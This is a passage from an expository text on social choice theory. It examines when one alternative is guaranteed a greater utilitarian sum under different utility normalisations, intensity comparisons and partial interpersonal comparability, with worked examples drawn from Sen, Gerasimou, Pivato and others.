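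An alternative x with a positive minimum lead over every rival y wins every head-to-head majority vote, since the voters who rank x first and y last are among those who prefer x to y. It also wins under the Borda count and any other rule that awards fixed points for each place, because the points, rescaled to run from 1 to 0, form a compatible profile.

Another of Brams and Sanver's examples shows that the converse is false. Three voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a, one ranks b, a, c and one ranks c, a, b. Every such points rule puts b first or joint first. But if the best cut-offs for a are the true ones, W(a) is 5 and W(b) is 3. This can happen because a points rule assigns the same list of numbers to every voter, while real voters may differ in how much they value their second choice.

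Approval ballots and unit-range utilities are interchangeable only for some purposes. Barrot, Gourvès and colleagues (2013), in *Possible Winners in Approval Voting*, show that it is computationally hard to decide whether a given set of two or more candidates could be exactly the set of tied winners. With utilities, which can take any value between 0 and 1, linear programming answers the same question efficiently.

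### The unit-sum condition

The unit-sum scale has m corners for each voter, one for each whole number r from 1 to m. Ebadian and colleagues show that at corner r, the voter's top r alternatives each have utility 1/r and the rest have utility 0. With three alternatives, the corners are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

At the last corner, the voter is indifferent between all the alternatives. A voter who prefers x to y may therefore contribute nothing to W(x) − W(y), even if they rank x first and y last. A voter who prefers y to x and ranks y in place r might give 1/r to each of their top r alternatives and 0 to x, which subtracts 1/r. This is the voter's greatest possible loss, because including further alternatives would only lower y's share. Hence

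L(x, y) = −(the sum of 1/r over all voters who prefer y to x),

where r is each such voter's rank for y.

This can never be positive, and a single dissenter makes it negative. With no dissenters it is 0, and W(x) is then greater than W(y) because rankings are read strictly. So on the unit-sum scale, x is guaranteed to be better than y exactly when x Pareto-dominates y. The scale limits how far x can fall behind, but it adds no guarantees beyond those that rankings already provide.

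So x is no longer a guaranteed winner in the ten-voter example. The following utilities strictly fit all the rankings, and each voter's utilities add up to 1.

| Number of voters | Ranking | Utility of x | Utility of y | Utility of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | x, z, y | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 4 | x, y, z | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1 | y, x, z | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 1 | z, x, y | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
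| Sum over all ten | | 3.15 | 3.89 | 2.96 |

Alternative y has the greatest total utility because y's supporter cares a great deal about the outcome and the other nine voters barely care. If instead the voter who ranks z first cared that much and everyone else were nearly indifferent, z would have the greatest total utility.

### Why the two scales differ

Every voter's best and worst alternatives are exactly 1 apart on the unit-range scale, but they can be anywhere from almost 0 to 1 apart on the unit-sum scale. Pulling all of a voter's unit-sum utilities towards their average of 1/m can make the voter's gains and losses arbitrarily small without changing the utilities' order or total. If this is done for everyone except the dissenters, whose utilities stay fixed, the dissenters eventually outweigh the rest. The rescaling lemma uses the same argument, except that it enlarges the loss instead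 of shrinking the gains.

Small changes to the definitions can therefore create or remove guarantees. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the unit-range scale that fixes only the best alternative at 1. Voters may then give every alternative 1, so no alternative is certain to have a greater total utility than another. Barrot finds the same in approval voting when voters may approve of every candidate. No candidate is ever certain to be the only winner, and a candidate is certain to at least tie for the win only if every voter ranks them first.

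Conversely, suppose unit-sum utilities must also give 0 to each voter's worst alternative. No voter can then be indifferent among all the alternatives, and one who ranks x first and y last must gain at least 1/(m − 1) from x over y. In the ten-voter example, four such voters gain at least ½ each, for a total of at least 2, while the one dissenter loses at most 1. So x is again a guaranteed winner, with a lead of at least 1.

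The unit-range scale gives stronger guarantees because it assumes more about the voters. Lee (2013), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, adopts the scale on the grounds that changing the zero and unit of a voter's utilities describes the same preferences differently. That is true of each voter separately, but a common range also gives equal weight to voters with unequal stakes. If W is meant to measure actual stakes, the guarantee for x in the ten-voter example depends on the absence of nearly indifferent voters like the nine in the table.

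### The effect of more alternatives

Guarantees on the unit-range scale become harder to obtain as the number of alternatives grows. A voter who ranks x first can rank only one rival last, and x's gain from that voter is guaranteed to be 1 only against that rival. The supporters of x must therefore spread their last places over all the rivals.

Suppose that, for each rival, d voters prefer that rival to x. For x to have a positive minimum lead over a given rival, at least d + 1 voters must rank x first and that rival last. Each voter ranks only one alternative last, so a positive minimum lead over all m − 1 rivals requires at least (m − 1)(d + 1) first places for x. With one dissenter per rival, x needs at least 4 first places when there are three alternatives and 20 when there are eleven. In the ten-voter example, x has eight first places, which would be enough for at most four rivals with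 one dissenter each.

Having more voters does not help guarantee that x wins if the proportion of dissenters stays the same. Suppose x has ten rivals and, for each rival, a tenth of the electorate prefers it to x. To guarantee that x wins, at least a tenth of the electorate would have to rank x first and that rival last. Each voter can rank only one rival last, so the ten groups would have to include everyone. Everyone would then rank x first, which is impossible because the dissenters do not.

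A popular second choice can also prevent a guarantee. Suppose 999 voters rank x, y, z and one ranks y, x, z. Because nobody ranks y last, the 999 might all regard y as almost as good as x, and the other voter's loss from choosing x over y could then exceed their combined gain. But x is guaranteed to be better than z, because 999 voters rank x first and z last and nobody prefers z to x.

Barrot's condition also covers approval ballots on which voters must approve of at least d and at most k candidates. A voter certainly supports x and not y if x is among their top d and y is below place k. The corresponding assumption about utilities is that each voter gives 1 to their top d alternatives and 0 to everything below place k. With ten alternatives, d = 3 and k = 7, a voter could give an alternative a certain gain against three rivals instead of one. Rankings and a common range do not justify this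 assumption about utilities, so the observer would need separate evidence for it.

### Adding and removing alternatives

The unit-range scale depends on which alternatives are on the list, and so do its guarantees. The table shows how x's minimum lead over y changes in the ten-voter example if we remove z, or if we keep z and add an alternative w that everyone ranks last.

| Alternatives on the list | Voters who rank x first and y last | Voters who prefer y to x | Minimum lead of x over y |
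|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| x, y, z | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| x, y, z, w | 0 | 1 | −1 |

No voter has changed their mind about x and y. But once every voter ranks w last, the voters who used to give y a utility of 0 might give it almost 1. An unwanted third alternative changed the winner in the same way in the earlier example of relative utilitarianism.

Adding an alternative can never raise x's minimum lead over y, because it does not change the number of voters who prefer y and cannot increase the number who rank x first and y last. It follows that removing an alternative can never lower this minimum. When only x and y remain, every voter puts them at opposite ends of the scale, so whichever has a majority is guaranteed to have the greater total utility. Someone who controls the list of alternatives can therefore sometimes secure a guarantee by removing alternatives, or destroy one by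 adding an alternative that everybody dislikes.

Guarantees from different lists of alternatives can't be combined. Suppose one voter ranks the alternatives x, y, z from best to worst, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. If we list only two alternatives at a time, x is guaranteed to be better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. These guarantees are consistent because each list gives the voters a different scale and so a different W. None of them holds when all three alternatives are on the list.

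Measuring each voter's range over a fixed reference list, as suggested earlier, avoids this. But a voter then provides a guaranteed gain only if x is the best and y the worst on the whole list, so a longer list makes guarantees rarer.

The unit-sum scale doesn't have this problem, because whether x Pareto-dominates y does not depend on the other alternatives. But if even one voter dissents, it provides no guarantee, however short the list of alternatives. If x and y are the only alternatives and nine of the ten voters prefer x, those nine might value the two almost equally, at about 0.5 each, while the tenth gives y a utility of 1 and x a utility of 0. Then W(y) is about 5.5 and W(x) is about 4.5.

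## Information about how strongly voters prefer

On the unit-range scale, the gain that rankings guarantee to a voter who prefers x to y is either 1 or 0. Evidence about strength of preference can guarantee gains in between. This evidence may be numerical, such as a limit on how much any voter could lose, or only comparative, such as a voter's statement that they prefer a to b more than they prefer c to d.

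### How large a majority must be

Suppose that utilities have a common unit. Everyone who prefers x to y gains at least g from x, everyone else prefers y, and each of these opponents loses at most h. If a share s of the n voters prefer x, then

W(x) − W(y) ≥ n[sg − (1 − s)h].

The right-hand side is positive exactly when

s > h/(g + h).

If each voter who prefers x to y gains at least g from having x instead of y, and each other voter loses at most h, then x is guaranteed to have greater total utility whenever the share of voters who prefer it exceeds h/(g + h). If the observer knows nothing else, this condition is also necessary, because every supporter might gain exactly g and every opponent might lose exactly h.

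| h/g | Share of voters x needs | Supporters x needs out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1/2 | 6 |
| 2 | more than 2/3 | 7 |
| 4 | more than 4/5 | 9 |
| 9 | more than 9/10 | 10 |

In the ten-voter example, x has nine supporters and one opponent against each rival, so it is a guaranteed winner if h is less than nine times g. If h is exactly nine times g, the sums could tie, for example when nine voters each gain 1 from x and the tenth loses 9.

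A simple majority is enough only in the first row, where no opponent can lose more than the least that a supporter gains. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *Simple Majority Voting*, thought it more acceptable to assume that voters may differ in how strongly they prefer an alternative than that they are all equal in this respect, since a minority may care much more than the majority about a particular issue.

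*Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms* (Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula with average gains and losses in place of bounds. In one example, five people vote on a change that gives each winner €2 and costs each loser €5. The formula gives a threshold of 5/7, or about 71%, so the change should need four votes. With only three, the winners would gain €6 in total and the losers would lose €10. The threshold doesn't depend on how likely people were to become losers, because the vote shows how many there are.

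When gains and losses vary, a threshold based on averages maximises the expected total but doesn't guarantee the greatest total in a particular vote, because the winners may gain less than average. People also find such thresholds hard to choose. Grüner and colleagues asked 130 participants to pick one for each of 21 distributions of gains and losses, before they knew whether they would win or lose. They tended to require more votes when losses were larger, but only about a third of their choices were the best available. On average, their choices would have forfeited more than a third of the attainable gains.

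Majority rule ignores how strongly voters prefer an alternative. The typical remedy, according to Nitzan and Nitzan in *Balancing Democracy*, is to require a larger majority, which they point out biases the decision towards one alternative, usually the status quo. A voting rule has to produce a decision, so y wins if x misses the threshold, even though missing the threshold for a guarantee doesn't establish that y is better. Suppose supporters of x gain between 1 and 3 units each, and opponents lose between 1 and 4. Then x is guaranteed to be better if more than 80% of voters prefer it, and y is guaranteed to be better if fewer than 25% prefer x. From 25% to 80%, neither is guaranteed to be better.

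### "At least" and "at most"

Even if each of x's nine supporters gains at least 100 units, or at least a million, x is not guaranteed to have a higher total utility than y as long as the one opponent could lose more than the supporters gain combined. A guarantee for x requires knowing both the least its supporters could gain and the most its opponents could lose. Knowing that supporters gain at most a certain amount, or that opponents lose at least a certain amount, can only help y.

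On a scale from 0 to 1, the opponent can lose at most 1, so the alternative that the nine supporters prefer has the greater total utility if each of them gains more than 1/9. This holds even on the unit-sum scale, where, without information about how strongly voters prefer, an alternative is guaranteed a greater total than another only if it Pareto-dominates it.

### Different bounds for different voters

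Using a single g for everyone wastes information, because the least enthusiastic supporter determines it. If supporter i gains at least gᵢ and opponent j loses at most hⱼ, then x is guaranteed better than y whenever

the sum of the supporters' gᵢ > the sum of the opponents' hⱼ.

In the ten-voter example, suppose the four voters who rank y last each gain at least 2 units from x rather than y, the other five supporters each gain at least 0.5, and the opponent loses at most 10. With g = 0.5 for everyone, x would need the support of more than 95% of the voters. But the individual bounds add up to 8 + 2.5 = 10.5, which is more than the opponent can lose, so x is guaranteed better than y. If the observer knows only a supporter's ranking, that supporter adds 0 to the total and does not weaken the other voters' bounds.

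*Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* (Azrieli and Kim, 2014) gives a related result for choices between two alternatives when the designer of the voting rule knows only each voter's expected gain. Among rules that give voters no incentive to lie, the one with the greatest expected total utility is a weighted majority vote. Each voter's weight corresponds to their expected gain if their favourite is chosen.

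### Strength known only as an order

Many people could not put a number on any of these gains, but a parent may still be sure that they prefer school a to school b more than they prefer c to d. The economist Georgios Gerasimou built a model of such comparisons, and notes in *Simple preference intensity comparisons* (2021) that evidence for them can come from survey ratings, response times or willingness to pay.

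The model assigns a number s(a, b) to each pair of alternatives, where a utility function would assign one to each alternative. It has three conditions:

- s(a, b) ≥ s(c, d) exactly when the person prefers a to b at least as much as c to d.
- s(b, a) = −s(a, b), so a positive number means that the person prefers the first alternative in the pair.
- If the person prefers a to b and b to c, then s(a, c) is at least as large as both s(a, b) and s(b, c).

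Only the order of the numbers has meaning. The number s(a, c) doesn't have to equal s(a, b) + s(b, c), as it would if each number were a difference between two utilities.

Some orders that satisfy the model therefore fit no utility function. Suppose a voter ranks a, b, c, d from best to worst and orders the gaps between them, from largest to smallest, as follows:

a–d, b–d, a–c, b–c, a–b, c–d.

The b–d gap is the sum of the b–c and c–d gaps, and the a–c gap is the sum of the a–b and b–c gaps. If these gaps were differences in utility, we could subtract the b–c gap from both sums. Since b–d is larger than a–c, c–d would then have to be larger than a–b. But the voter says that a–b is larger than c–d. No utility profile is compatible with this voter's statements, so the voter has no utilities to include in W.

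Gerasimou (2019), in the working-paper version of *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, counted how many of the model's possible orders of the gaps between alternatives fit a utility function when no two gaps are equal. With four alternatives, 240 of 384 do. With five, only 13,680 of 92,160 do, or about 15%. These figures don't measure how many real people hold each order. Gerasimou regards the orders that fit no utility function as perfectly reasonable. A utilitarian could reply that if a gap measures how much better one alternative is for someone, the gaps from A to B and from B to C must add up to the gap from A to C, so a voter with such an order has made a mistake. That reply is less convincing if the gaps describe only how strongly the person feels about each choice.

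When some utilities fit the order of a voter's utility gaps, multiplying them all by 10 leaves that order unchanged. By the rescaling lemma, knowing the order therefore guarantees no welfare winners beyond those that Pareto dominance already guarantees.

The order can be decisive, however, when combined with the unit-range scale. In the earlier example where 999 voters rank x, y, z and one ranks y, x, z, the scale alone did not guarantee that x was better than y. Suppose the 999 also prefer x to y more than they prefer y to z. Then y's utility is below 0.5 for each of them. Their combined gain from choosing x over y is more than 499.5, and the other voter loses less than 1, so x is guaranteed to be better than y.

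### Comparing orders between people

In *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, Gerasimou (2026) proposes a way to compare such orders between people without putting their utilities on a common scale. In the paper's allocation problem, n people each receive one of n items. Each person ranks the items and the gaps between them, with no ties. Each person therefore has n(n − 1)/2 gaps, which we can number from 1 for the smallest upwards.

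The rule is that Ann prefers a to b more than Bob prefers c to d if the a–b gap ranks higher in Ann's order than the c–d gap does in Bob's. Gerasimou presents this as an assumption about how to interpret the orders. The main argument for it is equal treatment. Both orders have the same number of positions, and if they contain all the relevant information about Ann and Bob, it is hard to justify giving one more weight than the other.

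The rule can rank allocations that Pareto dominance leaves unranked. Suppose two Pareto-optimal allocations differ only by swaps of items within one or more pairs of people. The first allocation **intensity-dominates** the second if, in every such pair, it gives the item both people prefer to the person whose preference for it is at least as strong as the other's, and strictly stronger in at least one pair. An allocation is **intensity-efficient** if it is Pareto-optimal and no other Pareto-optimal allocation intensity-dominates it.

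### Three football tickets

Gerasimou illustrates the idea with three fans and tickets to three World Cup matches. The table shows how much each fan values each ticket.

| Ticket | Fan 1 | Fan 2 | Fan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $2,000 | $100 | $20 |
| b | $1,500 | $40 | $30 |
| c | $800 | $20 | $50 |

In any Pareto-optimal allocation, fan 3 gets c, so fans 1 and 2 get a and b in some order. If fan 1 gets a, the valuations add up to 2,000 + 40 + 50 = $2,090. If fan 2 gets a, they add up to 1,500 + 100 + 50 = $1,650. Giving a to fan 1 therefore maximises the sum of valuations.

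Intensity-efficiency selects the other allocation, in which fan 2 gets a, because the a–b gap ranks higher among fan 2's three gaps than among fan 1's. For fan 1, the a–b gap of $500 is the smallest, since b–c is $700 and a–c is $1,200. For fan 2, the a–b gap of $60 is the second smallest, between b–c at $20 and a–c at $80.

This choice lowers the sum of valuations by $440. Whether it lowers welfare depends on what the dollars measure, since fan 1 may just be richer, as Gerasimou suggests. On the unit-range scale, fan 1's utility for b is 0.58 and fan 2's is 0.25. Fan 3 gets 1 either way. The other two fans' utilities sum to 1.25 if fan 1 gets a and 1.58 if fan 2 does, so normalising the valuations reverses the result.

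With three items, this agreement always holds. On the unit-range scale, a person's largest gap is 1, the middle one is more than 0.5 and the smallest is less than 0.5. A gap in a higher position is therefore larger than any gap in a lower position, even another person's, so an intensity-dominating swap always raises the sum of unit-range utilities.

### Why a stronger preference need not mean a greater sum

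The agreement can fail with four items. Suppose two people have the following unit-range utilities, and two others receive their favourites, c and d.

| Person | a | b | c | d | Position of the a–b gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0 | 3 |

The a–b gap ranks higher for person 2 than for person 1, so intensity-dominance favours giving a to person 2. But the gap is larger for person 1 (0.45) than for person 2 (0.35), so total utility is higher if person 1 receives a (1.65) than if person 2 does (1.55).

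When two people swap items, one gains and the other loses. The swap would be guaranteed to raise the sum if the gain were known to be larger than the loss in the unit used for W. A gap's position doesn't show this, because it compares the gap only with the same person's other gaps. So refining Pareto efficiency with information about intensity does not by itself guarantee a greater sum.

Even a correct ranking of voters' gains and losses by size would not settle most votes, because it leaves open how much larger one is than another. In the ten-voter example, the ranking would not determine whether one strong preference outweighs nine weaker ones.

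### When dominance goes round in a circle

Intensity-dominance can also be cyclic. In one of Gerasimou's examples, five people share five items. One person likes d best and another likes e best, and each gets their favourite in every Pareto-optimal allocation. The other three all rank a first, b second and c third. The table shows where these three people's gaps rank, out of ten.

| Gap | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
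|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| b–c | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| a–c | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Start by giving a to person 1, b to person 2 and c to person 3. Each of the following swaps produces an allocation that intensity-dominates the one before:

1. Persons 1 and 3 swap, because person 3 has the stronger preference for a over c.
2. Person 3 now has a and person 2 has b. They swap, because person 2 has the stronger preference between them.
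3. Person 3 now has b and person 1 has c. They swap, because person 1 has the stronger preference between them.
4. Person 2 now has a and person 1 has b. They swap, because person 1 has the stronger preference between them.

Everyone now has the item they started with. Every Pareto-optimal allocation in this example is dominated by another, so none is intensity-efficient. The cycle also shows that one allocation can intensity-dominate another without having a greater sum of utilities, since a sum cannot rise at every step and return to its starting value.

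The problem arises because person 1 has the strongest preference on each of the short steps, a–b and b–c, but the weakest on the longer gap, a–c. Gerasimou proves that an intensity-efficient allocation exists if the people and items divide into groups without such reversals. Within each group, there are as many items as people, and everyone ranks the group's items above all others and in the same order. A single order, allowing ties, also ranks the group's members from strongest to weakest preference on every short step and every longer gap. There may be one further group whose members all have different favourites. This condition is not necessary, and a complete characterisation remains an open problem.

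With three people and three items, an intensity-efficient allocation always exists. With more, cycles are possible but apparently rare. In a million randomly generated cases, Gerasimou found no intensity-efficient allocation in about 2 cases with four people and about 184 with five. Real preferences are not random, so these frequencies may not hold for real groups. Gerasimou's 2019 working paper had claimed that an intensity-efficient allocation exists in every such problem with strict preferences and intensities, but the later counterexamples contradict this.

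### The case for the refinement

Intensity-efficiency can be worth having even when it doesn't lead to greater total utility. Its best defence is that utilities may be unavailable, or may not exist in a form that can be added. Kenneth Arrow said of utilitarianism in a 1987 interview, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." If people can reliably tell which of two preferences is stronger but can't measure either, a criterion based on such comparisons uses what they know without requiring made-up numbers.

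Intensity efficiency can also narrow the choice. In Gerasimou's simulations with five people, an average of about 12 allocations were Pareto-optimal and 2.4 were intensity-efficient. A planner who used Pareto efficiency alone would have to choose among the 12 arbitrarily, or on grounds unrelated to how much people wanted the items. Intensity efficiency also gives a rich person no advantage for being able to pay more, unlike the sum of valuations in the ticket example.

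The equal-treatment argument is weaker when the planner has other evidence. If fan 1 has waited years to see match a and fan 2 hardly cares about football, the positions of their gaps don't show this relevant difference in how much they care. The positions also depend on which items are on the list, as unit-range utilities do.

People may also misreport their orders. Fan 1 could claim to prefer a to b more than b to c. The a–b gap would then be in position 2 for both fans, and neither allocation would dominate the other. Gerasimou acknowledges a similar problem with a procedure that first lets people choose items in random order and then makes swaps based on reported intensities. People have no reason to lie about their rankings in the first stage, but they can increase their chance of getting their favourite item by exaggerating the gap between it and the next.

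## Rough comparisons between people

People may exaggerate how strongly they prefer an alternative, but an observer can often judge roughly from their circumstances how one person's gain compares with another's loss. Sen (1999) gives the example of the emperor Nero, who according to legend played music while Rome burned. Almost anyone would accept that Nero gained less from the fire than the other Romans lost in total. That judgement does not require an exact rate for converting Nero's utility into anyone else's.

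### Uncertain weights

Suppose an observer knows everything about each voter's utilities except the zero and the unit, and picks a unit for each voter arbitrarily. Voter i's weight, bᵢ, is the number of common units that one of voter i's units is worth. In the model of partial comparability that Sen published in 1970, the observer doesn't know the weights, but does know that the list b₁, …, bₙ belongs to a set B of admissible lists. Alternative x ranks above y if

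b₁[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + … + bₙ[uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)] > 0

for every list in B. Each admissible list gives one compatible profile, so x ranks above y exactly when x is guaranteed better than y. (A one-page correction, *Interpersonal Comparison and Partial Comparability* (1972), followed the original paper.)

In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) describes B as a convex cone, which means that multiplying a whole admissible list by a positive number, or averaging two admissible lists, gives another admissible list. The observer loses no rankings by assuming either property, because multiplying every weight by 10 doesn't change the sign of the sum, and a sum that is positive under two lists is also positive under their average.

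If every list of positive weights is admissible, the rescaling lemma applies, and x ranks above y only if x Pareto-dominates y. If B contains only one list and its multiples, the weighted sum settles every comparison, as it does for a utilitarian who knows everyone's utilities. A set between these extremes ranks every pair that Pareto dominance ranks, and usually some others.

### Weights between 1 and k

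The simplest limit on the weights lets each of them take any value from 1 to k, independently of the others. Up to a change of the common unit, this means that nobody's weight is more than k times anybody else's. Let G be the total gain, in the chosen units, of everyone who prefers x to y, and let L be the total loss of everyone who prefers y. The weights least favourable to x give each gainer a weight of 1 and each loser a weight of k, so the lowest possible value of W(x) − W(y) is

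G − kL.

Therefore x is guaranteed better than y exactly when the total gains, G, exceed k times the total losses, L. By the same argument, y is guaranteed better when L exceeds kG.

For example, suppose three people gain 6, 4 and 2 from x rather than y, and two others lose 3 and 2. Total gains are 12 and total losses are 5.

| k | Lowest W(x) − W(y) | Highest W(x) − W(y) | Guaranteed better |
|---|---|---|---|
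| 1 | 7 | 7 | x |
| 2 | 2 | 19 | x |
| 3 | −3 | 31 | neither |

The guarantee for x holds as long as k is below 12/5 = 2.4. In the ten-voter example, suppose each voter's second choice lies halfway between the other two, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Against either rival, four of x's supporters gain 2 each and five gain 1 each, for a total of 13, while the dissenter loses 1. So x is a guaranteed winner if every voter's weight is known to be less than 13 times any other's. In Rome, if Nero gained 100 units from the fire and 100,000 others lost 1 unit each, we can conclude that the fire was bad overall if we know that Nero's weight is less than 1,000 times theirs.

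Knowing that some people's weights are linked makes a guarantee easier to get. Suppose that the person who gains 6 and the person who loses 3 are so alike that their weights must be equal. They then count as one person who gains 3. Total gains become 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 and total losses become 2, so x is guaranteed to be better for any k below 4.5.

Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, applies a similar limit to redistribution. Juan has $128 and Sue has $2,047. A tax takes $1,023 from Sue, but Juan receives only $385 because inefficiency wastes the other $638. Everyone's benefit from money is the base-2 logarithm of their wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds 1 unit. A unit of benefit may give different amounts of welfare to people with different personalities, but the planner knows that one person's welfare changes more than another's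 whenever their benefit changes more than twice as much. Juan ends up with $513, slightly more than four times what he had, so he gains just over 2 units. Sue ends up with $1,024, slightly more than half of what she had, so she loses just under 1 unit. Juan's gain is more than twice Sue's loss, so the transfer is an improvement even though it wastes more than 60% of the money.

This conclusion depends on both the logarithm and the limit of 2. If benefits were proportional to money, Sue's loss of 1,023 would be more than twice Juan's gain of 385, and the same limit would guarantee that the transfer lowers total utility.

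### Later versions of Sen's model

Ben Fine elaborated Sen's model in 1975, as did Blackorby (1975) in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*. Blackorby lets a person's weight vary from one choice to another, so that the more strongly someone feels about a choice, relative to some norm, the more say they have in it. Blackorby also shows how to find the least amount of interpersonal comparison needed to rank a given pair of alternatives. When the weights run from 1 to k, the ratio of gains to losses determines this amount. To rank a pair with gains of 12 and losses of 5, the observer needs to know only that k is below 2.4.

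Kaushik Basu's 1980 version needs less information about each person. Expected utility theory covers lotteries with every possible probability, but Basu's "quasicardinal" utility functions require consistent preferences only between fifty-fifty lotteries. These preferences are enough to compare a person's gains. If someone prefers an even chance of a or d to an even chance of b or c, then u(a) + u(d) is greater than u(b) + u(c), so the gain from b to a is larger than the gain from d to c.

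*Multiperson utility* (Baucells and Shapley, 2008) starts with the preferences of small groups. A pair of people who can jointly rank all lotteries must have settled how their units of utility compare. The main axiom, the Extended Pareto Rule, is that if two groups with no members in common both prefer x to y, then so does the combined group. It implies that the rates of exchange between people's units must be consistent. If one of Ann's units is worth 2 of Bob's, and one of Bob's is worth 3 of Carol's, then one of Ann's must be worth 6 of Carol's. Apart from some degenerate cases, a group of n people therefore needs only n − 1 paired comparisons to fix everyone's weights, provided that the pairs connect the whole group. For ten people, that means comparing 9 of the 45 possible pairs.

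When comparisons are rough, relying on only a few of them can produce large errors, because errors multiply along a chain. Suppose each comparison is accurate only to within a factor of 2 in either direction. After two links, the comparison between Ann and Carol may be wrong by a factor of 4. If ten people form a single chain, the comparison between the two ends has nine links and may be wrong by a factor of 512. Comparing everyone with the same person is better, since any two people are then at most two links apart. Additional direct comparisons can narrow the range further.

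### Where rough comparisons come from

Bezembinder and Van Acker criticised the source of the weights in Sen's model in 1987. A person's choices between flats that differ in size and price show how that person trades size against price, but a group's choices do not show in the same way how one member's utility compares with another's. The weights must therefore rest on facts established beforehand, which the model does not provide.

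Pivato looks for rough comparisons of welfare among those that people already make. Somebody whose family is healthy and safe is surely better off than somebody whose family is suffering in a concentration camp. People also compare themselves with their past and possible future selves, who may have quite different personalities. A depressed person deciding whether to start therapy, for example, has to consider how well off they would be if it changed how they think and feel. If people can compare different versions of themselves, they can plausibly make some comparisons between themselves and others. Sen cites a related argument by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who thought it hard to see how people could understand much about other minds without comparing them with their own.

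These arguments support comparisons between people who are in very different situations or who are much alike. They don't help an observer tell which of two comfortable people with different tastes would gain more from a new park. Pivato accepts that such precise comparisons may be impossible, but argues that many public decisions, such as whether to fund disaster relief, don't need them.

Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, distinguishes an epistemological and a metaphysical view of comparisons that nobody can make. On the epistemological view, the question of which person is better off has a true answer, but we don't know it and perhaps never could. On the metaphysical view, the question is meaningless. The test for a guaranteed winner is the same on both views. But when x has the greatest sum under some admissible weights and y under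 others, more evidence about the voters could reveal which is really best only if the epistemological view is correct.

People's own preferences may also be incomplete. Danan, in *Partial utilitarianism*, represents each person by a set of utility functions instead of one, and proves that no social ranking can then satisfy expected utility theory, the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives together. Danan proposes that society use a set of utilitarian criteria, and gives two ways to apply them. The first, as in Sen's model, ranks one lottery above another only when every criterion favours it, so some lotteries are left unranked. The second judges each lottery by its worst result under any of the criteria, which ranks all lotteries but gives up the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

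### Comparing sorted utilities

Sometimes it is easier to tell who is better off than to tell who gains more. Suppose Ann prefers y and Bob prefers x, and an observer can rank their positions under the two alternatives as follows, from best off to worst off:

1. Bob under x
2. Ann under y
3. Ann under x
4. Bob under y

The better-off person under x is better off than the better-off person under y, and the worse-off person under x is better off than the worse-off person under y. So x must have the greater total utility, whatever the size of the steps between the positions.

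This is an example of the Suppes–Sen principle, from work by the philosopher Patrick Suppes in 1966 and by Sen in 1970. Suppose the n voters' utilities, sorted from highest to lowest, are a₁, …, aₙ under x and b₁, …, bₙ under y. If aₖ ≥ bₖ for every k, and aₖ > bₖ for at least one, then x is guaranteed better than y.

To prove this, note that sorting utilities doesn't change their sum, so

W(x) − W(y) = (a₁ − b₁) + … + (aₙ − bₙ).

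No bracket is negative and at least one is positive.

The condition is also necessary if the observer knows only the order of the utility levels. Suppose bₖ is greater than aₖ for some k. Then at least k people have utility bₖ or more under y, but at most k − 1 do under x. Adding a positive number M to every utility level that is at least bₖ, under both alternatives, preserves the order of all the levels. It adds at least kM to W(y) and at most (k − 1)M to W(x), so y has the greater sum when M is large enough.

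In the first example, the sorted utilities are 6, 6, 1 for x and 8, 5, 5 for y. The highest and lowest utilities are greater for y, but the middle one is greater for x, so the order of the levels does not determine which sum is greater. This is why stretching the levels from 1, 5, 6 and 8 to 1, 5, 20 and 21 changed the winner.

If x passes the test, it has the greater sum of utilities, and it still does if one first takes the square root of every utility or applies any other increasing function to them all. Prioritarians and anyone who uses leximin must therefore agree that x is better. This agreement makes the principle persuasive, but it also means the principle cannot settle any case in which these views conflict. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, develop an incomplete ranking for people who all want to reduce inequality but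 disagree about how much it matters.

### Matching losses to gains

An observer who can't rank people's levels may still be able to rank the sizes of their gains and losses. Suppose the observer can match each person who loses from x rather than y with a different person whose gain is at least as large as that loss. Then

W(x) − W(y) = the sum of (gain − loss) over all matched pairs + the gains of everyone left over.

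No term is negative, so W(x) is at least as great as W(y). If someone who gains is left unmatched, or if some gain is larger than the loss matched with it, then x is guaranteed to be better than y.

One can check whether such a matching exists by sorting the gains and the losses from largest to smallest and pairing them in that order. With gains of 9, 5, 4 and 1 and losses of 6 and 3, this pairs the loss of 6 with the gain of 9 and the loss of 3 with the gain of 5. If pairing in order fails, no other matching works. A failure at the k-th pair means that k losses are at least as large as the k-th largest loss, but fewer than k gains are that large, so at least one of those losses must go unmatched.

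If the observer knows only the order of these gains and losses, x is not guaranteed to be better when the matching fails. Adding a positive number M to every gain and loss at least as large as the k-th largest loss preserves their order. This adds at least kM to total losses and at most (k − 1)M to total gains, so y has the greater sum when M is large enough. For example, if four people each gain 5 and one loses 6, the matching fails even though the gains total 20. An observer who knows only that the loss is larger than each gain cannot rule out gains of 1 each and a loss of 1,000.

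In the ten-voter example, only one voter prefers y to x, so the observer needs to find just one supporter of x who gains at least as much as that voter loses. The other eight supporters may gain very little. To guarantee that x also beats z in total utility, the observer needs one supporter who gains at least as much as the voter who ranks z first would lose. Similarly, if one Roman lost at least as much from the fire as Nero gained, the fire was bad overall, as long as it harmed other people too and nobody else enjoyed it.

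This test requires comparisons of actual gains between people, not just of the positions of gaps in each person's own order, which Gerasimou uses.

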